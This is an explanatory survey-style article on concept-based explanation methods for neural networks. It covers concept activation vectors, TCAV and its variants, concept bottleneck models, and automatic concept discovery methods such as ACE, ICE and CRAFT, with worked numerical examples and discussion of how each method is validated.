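# Concept-based explanation methods for neural networks: validation across datasets and tasks, and technology readiness

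## What concept-based explanations are and what it means to validate them

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network responds to in terms that people use, such as "striped", "wheel" or "bone spur". They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, check or rely on them. Most of the early work, from about 2017 onwards, dealt with image classifiers, and researchers have since extended the idea to medical scans, language models and other applications. The methods differ in where their concepts come from and in whether they examine a finished network or change how the network is built. Researchers need separate evidence to show that a method's explanations are true of the network and that they are useful.

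### From pixels to concepts

A network that sorts photographs into classes such as "zebra" receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives one score for each class. The list that a layer produces for a given photograph is that layer's activation. If the list has *m* numbers, the activation is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In a convolutional network, the most common type in this literature, a layer outputs a stack of small grids, which the analyst flattens into a single list whose length is the grid width times the grid height times the number of grids. People can seldom interpret the individual numbers in an activation.

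A saliency map explains a photograph's high zebra score by highlighting the pixels where a slight change would most affect the score. But a bright patch on the animal's flank could reflect stripes, strong contrast or the outline of the body. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) make the general point that knowing which part of an image a network relies on may not explain what it detects there. Each map also covers only one photograph, so learning about zebras as a class means looking through many maps and generalising by eye. A concept-based explanation would state that "striped" matters to the class "zebra" and attach a number to that claim.

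The zebra example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which also tested how well people read saliency maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of the two had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was small and used two kinds of map. Kim and colleagues were also proposing the competing concept-based method, and they did not run a matching trial in which people read concept scores.

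### Concepts, probe datasets and linear classifiers

There is no agreed definition of a concept. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines it as any notion that can be described in natural language and used to label an input or part of one, which includes scenes ("rainy"), whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, thought a precise definition hard to give and asked for three properties instead: an example of the concept should be meaningful on its own; the examples should look alike and differ from those of other concepts; and the concept should be important, meaning that the network needs it to predict the class correctly. It seems cleaner to define a concept as a property that people can name or recognise, and to leave importance out, because an explanation is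 meant to show whether a property matters to the network.

A trained network has no labelled representation of a concept such as "striped", so the analyst has to define the concept with examples, which make up the probe dataset. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the simplest form of this dataset, which consists of positive samples that show the concept and negative samples drawn at random. The dataset can be small. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Other analysts use large labelled collections such as Broden, which combines four image datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts. The probe dataset is usually separate from the network's training data. According to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by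 whether they have concept labels.

The analyst runs every probe image through the network, records the activation at one chosen layer, and, without changing the network, trains a small second model, called a probe, to tell the "striped" activations from the rest. The probe is usually a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the activation *z* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and classifies the activation as "striped" if the total *z* · *v* + *b* is above zero. The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary through activation space. The weights *v* form an arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the side where the striped images lie, and that arrow is the concept activation vector (CAV).

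A probe should be judged by its accuracy on images it has not seen. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on 100 images each. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%. With so many numbers per activation and so few images, some boundary will nearly always separate the training images.

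### Finished networks, built-in concepts and discovered concepts

A probe is a post-hoc method, meaning that it examines a network after training. The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a model in two stages. A function *g* maps the input *x* to a short list of named concepts, and a function *f* maps that list to the output, so the prediction *f*(*g*(*x*)) depends on the input only through the concepts. The main example grades knee arthritis from x-rays using ten features that radiologists score, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the predicted grade changes. Training requires concept labels as well as grades. On the x-rays, the version that trained *g* and *f* together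 had a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On a task with 200 bird species it did somewhat worse, with a classification error of 19.9% against 17.5%.

Bottleneck models also need validating, because the design forces the prediction through units named after concepts but does not ensure that those units encode only those concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, re-examined the CUB bird dataset. Koh and colleagues had given all images of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, and these agree with the annotators' labels for individual images in only about 82% of cases. A classifier given only the per-image labels identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models report over 70%. This gap is weak evidence on its own, because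 the labels are noisy and a model may pick up real visual detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The stronger evidence is that when the network could see only small patches of the image, the species accuracy that a classifier could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the information in a score for, say, beak shape had evidently come from somewhere other than the beak.

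Methods also differ in who provides the concepts. Kim and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both start from concepts that a person supplies, so the analyst learns only about properties somebody thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. Automatic concept discovery methods search the activations for recurring clusters, directions or parts, and leave the naming until afterwards. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied their method to a widely used image classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst working from a prepared list could easily have missed this. Discovery can also be built into the network. Poeta and colleagues describe networks that learn prototypes, such as a hooked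 beak taken from a training image, and classify new images by their resemblance to these prototypes.

### Four questions about one explanation

Suppose an analyst reports that the zebra classifier relies on stripes. A sceptic could ask whether the network represents the concept, whether the network uses it, whether the finding holds on other data, or whether the explanation helps a person do something. A network must represent a concept in some form to use it, but otherwise a yes to one question does not answer the others.

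A probe's above-chance accuracy on new images can be weak evidence that a layer represents the probe's concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for "horse", collected horse-free pictures that it wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those pictures in place of the horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained without a single true example of their concept reached 74% accuracy, against 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would be the same direction), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that share a setting. An analyst with an accurate horse probe therefore knows that something which tends to accompany horses can be read from the layer, and perhaps not much more. The experiment covered only objects, in one layer of one network,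 and probes for textures such as stripes might be more reliable.

Whether a network uses a concept is harder to establish. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows why with a toy network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, as input. One internal unit holds *i* + *j*, a second holds *k*, and a third holds *i* + *j* + *k*. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read *i* + *j* from the first unit without error, but changing that unit's value would not change the output.

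The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs of skin lesions and then audited it on photographs into which they had inserted an artificial microscope lens. The early layers represented the lens, but it faded from the activations about four layers before the output. No training image had contained the lens, so the network could not have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. A linear probe flagged the lens even though the network did not use it. The lens's score rose as Rane and colleagues placed it more often in the audit data's melanoma images, reaching 12% of the total importance shared among 18 candidate concepts and classes, although the network had not changed. Their own measure is the share of variation in a layer's activations that each concept explains after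 accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. For the lens, it stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

Rane and colleagues could be sure of the answer because they controlled the training data, which hospitals rarely can. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out that a chest x-ray model may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it remained unclear how to establish whether the model uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the activations or by other means. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance.

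Even the result of an intervention depends on the test. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Two standard networks classified these images mostly by texture, although linear classifiers could identify the shape from their late convolutional layers with 78% and 66% accuracy, where chance is about 6%. For some years this looked like another case of a concept that is represented but little used. Then Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A network of one of those two types kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shape. Evidently,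 the cue a network follows when cues conflict can differ from the one it depends on when they agree, and "uses shape" could refer to either.

A concept-based explanation depends on the probe dataset as well as on the network, so a finding may not hold on other data even if the network stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, by fitting its predictions to the concept labels in two public image collections. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other.

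Whether an explanation helps a person depends on the task, such as catching an error, deciding whether to trust a prediction, or repairing the model. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output, those given a concept explanation were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those shown example images instead. This difference was small relative to the variation between participants. Faithful explanations can fail to help people, and the confident wrong answers about saliency maps suggest that misleading explanations can convince them.

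A method can be widely published and still not be ready for use. A paper needs a favourable answer to only one of these questions, on some public dataset, and Ramaswamy and colleagues observed that research has concentrated on new methods at the expense of checking what shapes their output. To be ready for use, a tool needs good answers to all four questions on the network, data and task where people will rely on it. Engineers grade this readiness in levels.

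## How concept activation vectors work

A concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" does not by itself show how the concept affects a network's "zebra" score. To find out, an analyst has to measure how the score changes when an activation moves in the CAV's direction. Kim and colleagues proposed a way to do this, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), in the paper that introduced CAVs. Most later methods in this family keep TCAV's sequence of steps and replace one or two of them.

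### From examples to a TCAV score

The analyst first trains a linear classifier to separate concept images from random images by their activations at a chosen layer, then rescales the classifier's weight vector to length 1 to get the CAV *v*. The CAV leaves out the classifier's constant *b*, which affects the boundary's position but not its orientation.

The remaining steps use photographs of the class itself. Let *z* be the activation of one zebra photograph at the chosen layer, and let *h*(*z*) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from it. Kim and colleagues use the raw score, before the network converts its class scores into probabilities. Adding a small amount *ε* of the CAV to *z* nudges the activation towards "striped". The photograph's sensitivity *S* is the resulting change in the zebra score per unit of movement:

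*S* = [*h*(*z* + *εv*) − *h*(*z*)] / *ε*, as *ε* shrinks towards zero.

This is a directional derivative, and calculus gives a quicker way to compute it:

*S* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*z*) lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. Standard deep-learning software can compute it directly, so the analyst does not have to alter any activations or retrain the network. The last step is a count:

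TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with *S* > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra photograph. A score near 0 means it does so for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent direction.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. Two striped images have the activations (7, 3) and (4, 7), and two random images have (3, 0) and (0, 4). These four points form a square, so a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, puts the boundary halfway between the two pairs. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the striped pair, is (4, 3). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV, *v* = (0.8, 0.6). As a check, *z* · *v* is 7.4 for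 both striped images and 2.4 for both random ones.

Suppose also that the later layers compute the zebra score as *h*(*z*) = *z*₂² − *z*₁*z*₂. The gradient is then (−*z*₂, 2*z*₂ − *z*₁). Photograph A has the activation (1, 2), so its gradient is (−2, 3) and its sensitivity is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. The same arithmetic for five zebra photographs gives:

| Photograph | Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity *S* | *S* > 0? |
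|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−2, 3) | 0.2 | yes |
| B | (2, 4) | (−4, 6) | 0.4 | yes |
| C | (3, 5) | (−5, 7) | 0.2 | yes |
| D | (5, 8) | (−8, 11) | 0.2 | yes |
| E | (12, 13) | (−13, 14) | −2.0 | no |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

### What counting signs throws away

The average sensitivity of the same five photographs is −0.2, because a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score slightly on four of them and lowers it a lot on the fifth. The TCAV score of 0.8 correctly gives the share of photographs on which the zebra score rises, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the size of an effect. A concept that raises the class score on every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, whether the increases are tiny or large. Kim and colleagues noted that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and that an analyst could instead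 use a measure that includes their magnitudes.

Because the TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, a small change in the CAV can also change the score a lot. Suppose the analyst computes the CAV as the mean striped activation minus the mean random activation, which gives the same CAV as the SVM for the original four images. If one random image had the activation (0, 4.4) instead of (0, 4), the difference would be (4, 2.8), and the CAV would tilt by less than two degrees. The sensitivities of photographs C and D would become negative, and the TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

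The example is contrived, but real classes also contain photographs with sensitivities close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, call these borderline points. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, and their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed. In most of these settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline points, whose sensitivities can still change sign when the CAV is almost settled.

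### The significance test

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, which turns a TCAV score of *p* into 1 − *p* if no sensitivity is zero. Scores from random CAVs therefore average 0.5, but individual scores can be extreme. In the worked example, the five gradients point in such similar directions that about 95% of possible CAV directions would give a score of exactly 0 or 1, so a single high score is weak evidence.

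Kim and colleagues deal with this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times. Each run keeps the concept images, draws a new batch of random images, trains a new CAV and computes a new TCAV score. A two-sided *t*-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5:

*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √*R*), where *R* is the number of runs.

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when an analyst tests several hypotheses, and they discard CAVs that fail. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

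A significant result shows that the score reliably differs from 0.5, but the difference may be small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 gives *t* ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant. The test also cannot detect a flaw in the concept images, because every run uses the same ones. If all the striped images showed animals, all 500 CAVs could point partly towards "animal" and still pass.

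Analysts need to check what a CAV represents. Kim and colleagues sorted new images by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV represented suits or ties. They also compared TCAV scores with the known behaviour of their networks trained on captioned pictures.

### Measured quantities

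Some concepts are matters of degree, such as the size of cell nuclei, which pathologists use in grading breast cancer. "Large nuclei" has no natural cutoff, so *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the classifier with a regression. Each concept image has a measured value *c*, such as the average area of its nuclei, and least squares finds the vector *v* for which *z* · *v* best predicts *c*. The vector points towards activations of images with larger nuclei, and the sensitivity formula stays the same.

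Graziani and colleagues also replaced the sign count with a score they call Br:

Br = *R*² × (mean of the sensitivities / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the regression accounts for, so a poor fit pulls the score towards zero. All the Br scores are then divided by the largest absolute value among them, so that they lie between −1 and 1. For the five zebra photographs, the mean divided by the standard deviation is about −0.22, so Br would be negative where TCAV gives 0.8.

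They tried both scores on a network that classifies patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or not. For the contrast of the texture inside the nuclei, TCAV was 0.75 and Br 0.25, both indicating that higher contrast pushes the network towards "tumour". The results differed for the Euler coefficient, which describes the shape of the nuclei. Its regression fit was so unstable that the vectors may have been random directions. Over 30 repetitions, the significance test gave *p* = 0.01 for its TCAV scores, which met the chosen threshold, and *p* = 1.0 for its Br scores. Weighting Br by *R*² evidently helped here. But Br, like TCAV, does not measure the strength of an effect, since multiplying every sensitivity by ten would leave it unchanged.

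### Concepts that no straight boundary can separate

A CAV exists only if a flat boundary separates the concept examples from the others reasonably well. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where this fails. Suppose a layer places tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows at the other two corners. The network can classify all four animals because a straight line can separate any one from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the striped and plain examples sit in separate clusters.

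Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region that can consist of several clusters. They use a kernel, a function whose value is high when two activations are close together. Roughly, an activation belongs to the region if its average closeness to the concept examples exceeds its average closeness to the negative examples. In practice, they train a kernel-based SVM, which stores fewer examples. Its boundary can curve, so there is no single direction along which to take a derivative. They therefore define a new score, TCAR, as the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept region.

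Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true proportion of each class's examples that show the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on bird photographs. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. However, the comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates how often a concept is present in a class, while TCAV estimates how the class score responds to the concept. Because the TCAR formula does not use the class score, TCAR would still be close to 1 if a network encoded stripes in every zebra photograph without using them to classify the image. TCAR's more accurate concept classifiers help show what a layer represents, but TCAR cannot replace TCAV as a test of what the network uses.

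### A cheaper and sometimes truer direction

A classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept even when a flat boundary separates the examples well. Suppose the first number in an activation records stripes plus brightness, and the second records brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the stripes, so a good classifier would have weights close to (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). If the zebra score depended only on brightness and fell as brightness rose, the classifier's CAV would give "striped" a TCAV score of 1, although stripes had no effect.

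Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe this problem and propose a pattern-based CAV, which for a yes-or-no concept is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the other images. They tested it on networks where they could add or remove a concept and record how the activation moved. The concepts were timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in hand x-rays, and body parts of synthetic birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network type, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. The SVM still separated the two sets of images better, so high classifier accuracy does not guarantee an accurate direction. The difference of means can also pick up unrelated features. If the striped images happen to be darker on average, for example, the vector will include darkness.

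Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at the same direction while trying to save computing time. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the activations, concept and random together, from the mean of the concept activations, and rescales the result to length 1. The overall mean lies on the line between the concept mean and the random mean, so this vector points the same way as the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it would match the SVM's CAV if both sets of activations followed normal distributions with equal spread in every direction and nearly all the examples helped determine the SVM's boundary, though they call these assumptions strong. In practice, the two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network.

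Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV is on average 46.4 times, and at most 63.6 times, faster than the SVM, although the times they list for individual networks give ratios from about 36 to more than 120. For EVA-02-L/14, a recent image network whose layers output about 900,000 numbers on average, computing one CAV took 6.1 seconds with FastCAV and 301.6 seconds with the SVM. At those speeds, a significance test with 500 runs for one concept in one layer would take about 50 minutes with FastCAV and 42 hours with the SVM.

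FastCAV and the SVM had almost the same accuracy on this network, at 0.89 and 0.88. FastCAV was more stable across different sets of random images, with an average similarity of 0.68 between CAVs for the same concept, compared with 0.22 for the SVM. Part of this advantage comes from the formula, because the mean of the concept images is the same in every run. The 0.68 therefore does not measure how much FastCAV's CAVs would change with new concept images.

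### A smoother score

Better CAVs do not remove the instability that comes from counting signs. If a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, its vote is effectively a coin toss. The vote then has a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1, however many images the analyst uses to train the CAV. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each vote of 0 or 1 with a value in between:

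soft vote = Φ(*κS*/*τ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. *τ* is the standard deviation that this photograph's sensitivity would have if the analyst recomputed the CAV many times, drawing new images each time. The analyst can estimate it from the photograph's gradient and the scatter of the CAV. *κ* sets how sharply the vote moves from 0 to 1, and a very large *κ* reproduces ordinary TCAV. The class score is the average of the soft votes.

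In the worked example, suppose each of the CAV's two numbers varies independently from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.1. With *κ* = 1, photographs A to E get soft votes of 0.71, 0.71, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.15. Their average is 0.54 instead of 0.8, which better reflects how close four of the sensitivities are to zero. If the errors in the sensitivities are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior expectation, each vote at *κ* = 1 is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive.

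Another setting of *κ* reproduces the average result of running TCAV several times on separate batches of images, but needs only one CAV. For a neutral concept, Schnoor and colleagues calculate that its variance is 2/3 that of the repeated runs when there are two batches, and that this ratio falls towards 2/π, or 0.64, as the number of batches grows. They also tested the method on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the CAV for each setting. This version had the lowest variance of the four they compared and ranked the concepts almost exactly as repeated TCAV did.

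The two analyses of variance lead to conflicting advice on how to use a fixed supply of images. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with modest samples. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the images, because smaller batches produce noisier CAVs and pull the average score towards 0.5. By their formula, a photograph whose true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero has an expected vote of 0.98 with a single CAV, 0.84 with the images split into four batches, and 0.69 with sixteen.

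The disagreement is partly about which score to use. For ordinary TCAV, repeated runs reduce the variance, and the significance test requires them. The case for using a single CAV depends on soft votes. The proof that soft votes never increase the variance assumes that the analyst knows the CAV's scatter exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it. Soft votes also account only for sampling noise, so they cannot correct a CAV that points towards the wrong concept.

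### Choices left to the analyst

Anyone who runs TCAV has to settle several matters that the method leaves open, and each of them can change the result.

The first step is to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect colours well in every layer of a network, but recognised objects and people better in the later layers. Testing only the last layer is risky, however, because if the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* shows that CAVs from different layers can also lead to conflicting conclusions.

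The negative examples determine what the CAV contrasts the concept with. A "striped" CAV trained against random images separates striped images from images in general. In many of their experiments, Kim and colleagues instead used relative CAVs, whose negatives are images of competing concepts. A CAV trained on stripes against dots and meshes measures whether the network responds to stripes in particular, rather than to any bold texture.

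Sample size covers both the number of concept images and the number of random images. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for some of their concepts. Random images are usually easier to collect, but adding more of them helps only up to a point. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/*N* rule assumes a fixed set of concept images. Schnoor and colleagues show that if the concept images are themselves a sample, some variance remains even with unlimited random images, and only more concept images can reduce it.

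The type of classifier and its settings both affect the CAV. The original TCAV code offers a linear SVM and logistic regression, and the difference of means is a third option. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier-based CAVs depend on how strongly the analyst penalises large weights and on whether the analyst first rescales the activations, which many users don't do. The difference of means has no such settings to tune. The significance test does not measure the effect of changing the layer, concept images, type of negatives or classifier, because these stay the same in all 500 runs.

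## How concepts are found automatically

TCAV requires a person to choose the concept images. Automatic discovery methods take candidate concepts from the network's activations on photographs of a class. The first widely used method grouped pieces of images that produced similar activations. Most later methods break the activations into components, which lets an analyst measure how much an explanation leaves out.

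### ACE: grouping pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues called their method Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It needs a trained classifier and some photographs of one class. For "police van", the steps are:

1. Take 50 training photographs and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments tend to hold whole objects, middle-sized ones parts such as wheels, and small ones textures or colours.
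2. Crop a rectangle around each segment, paint everything outside the segment grey, and stretch the result to the network's input size.
3. Pass these pictures through the network and record their activations at a late layer, where nearby activations usually come from pictures that look alike to people.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that looks for 25 centres so that each activation lies close to one of them.
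5. Discard outliers. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drops clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs. A cluster of grass from one photograph would go, but asphalt, which appears under almost every van, would stay.
6. Use each remaining cluster as the concept images for a CAV and compute its TCAV score.

For police vans, the tyres and the police logo came out as important, but the asphalt did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats. Schmalwasser and colleagues later used FastCAV for the last step and found it suitable for that as well.

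### Where the segments mislead

The segmentation algorithm uses only the image's pixels. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that a segment therefore may not match anything the network distinguishes. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the algorithm for its speed and accepted that some segments would be meaningless or mix several textures.

Stretching a crop changes its proportions and removes information about its size. A lamp post in a crop of 20 by 200 pixels becomes ten times wider relative to its height. Losing the size can help ACE group similar objects, as when it put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. But if a network distinguished toy vans from real ones by the size of their windows, ACE could not show this.

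The grey fill is another problem. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that many fill colours can bias a network's predictions. The fill also outlines each segment, so a wheel and a face might be clustered together because both are discs on a grey background.

ACE also discards most of the image segments it produces. Segmenting 50 photographs three times gives 7,250 segments, but 25 clusters of 40 can hold at most 1,000 of them. ACE does not measure what the other 86% or more contained. The remaining concepts can still be redundant. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently.

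### Factorizing the activations

Matrix factorization avoids forcing each piece of an image into a single cluster. The analyst puts the activations of many pieces into a table *A*, with one row for each piece and one column for each number in the layer's output. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*, with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

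If *A* has *n* rows and *p* columns and the analyst asks for *r* concepts, *U* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *W* has *r* rows and *p* columns. Each row of *W* is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, much like a CAV. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one piece contains. The algorithm adjusts both tables to minimize the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UW*. The activations must also be non-negative, which is true of most convolutional networks because their layers replace negative numbers with zero.

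Suppose a layer outputs three numbers, and an analyst uses *r* = 2 to factorize the activations of four crops from zebra photographs. The rows of *W* are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The first row's largest entry in *U* is for a crop of a belly, and the second row's is for a crop of the ground, so the analyst names the rows "stripes" and "grass".

| Crop | Activation (row of *A*) | Stripes (*U*) | Grass (*U*) |
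|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Ground | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Legs in grass | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Belly above grass | (6, 1, 4) | 3 | 1 |

The legs crop is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3). The fit is exact here, but real activations always leave a remainder. *k*-means would assign this crop to only one of the two clusters.

Banning negative numbers makes the concepts easier to read. Without the ban, the directions (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 0) would reproduce the four activations equally well. But the legs crop would be 1.5 times the first direction minus 0.5 times the second, which is hard to put into words.

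The ban on negative numbers does not always leave only one solution, though. If the analyst had only the legs and belly crops, those two activations could themselves serve as the concepts, with no error and no negative numbers. The result also depends on *r*. With *r* = 1, the best single direction is about (1, 0.34, 0.84), roughly three parts stripes to two parts grass. This mixture still accounts for 84% of the sum of the squared activations, so a close fit does not show that a direction represents only one concept. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mostly on language models, also rewrite activations as combinations of learned directions, but they use far more directions.

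### ICE: measuring what the explanation loses

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies this factorization in a framework called ICE. ICE uses the positions in a convolutional layer's grid instead of ACE's segments. A layer with a 7 × 7 grid gives 49 rows of *A* for each photograph, without any cutting, stretching or painting.

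"Invertible" means the analyst can go back from the explanation to a prediction. Multiplying *U* by *W* gives approximate activations, which the rest of the network can turn into class scores. The gap between these scores and the original ones measures how much information the explanation has lost.

ICE normally works at the last layer before the class scores, where each score is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose the zebra score is *z*₁ − 2*z*₂ + *z*₃. One unit of stripes adds 2 + 1 = 3 to it, and one unit of grass adds −2 + 1 = −1. The legs crop therefore scores 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which matches the score calculated directly from its activation. TCAV's scores at this layer could only be 1 for stripes and 0 for grass, whereas ICE also gives the size of each effect.

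Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative factorization with *k*-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA reproduced the networks' predictions best and *k*-means worst. Factorization was close to PCA, although the gap grew with the number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues still recommend factorization because people matched image regions to its concepts more accurately than to PCA's. They also suggest that where an exact explanation is essential, a user could discard the network's final layers and deploy the approximation itself. With 30 or more concepts, this would lower accuracy by 2% to 5%.

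### CRAFT: splitting concepts and ranking them

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) returns to pieces of images but uses plain rectangular crops. Modern networks are usually trained on such crops, so they need no grey paint, though they still need resizing. CRAFT also chooses photographs by the network's prediction instead of the label, because using only correctly classified photographs would hide the causes of errors. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts from the shovel class, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants".

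They also use crops because, they say, ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues make every grid position a row in the same table, so the factorization itself does not separate the two. ICE would separate them only if the network's activations for grass depended on where it was.

CRAFT's first addition is recursion. Near the output, a network tends to merge the activations of everything belonging to a class, so one direction may combine several things that people would keep apart. When a concept is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest entries in that concept's column of *U* and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. The new directions are sub-concepts, which the analyst can split in the same way. This partly solves the problem of choosing a layer,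 but a person still has to decide which concepts to split.

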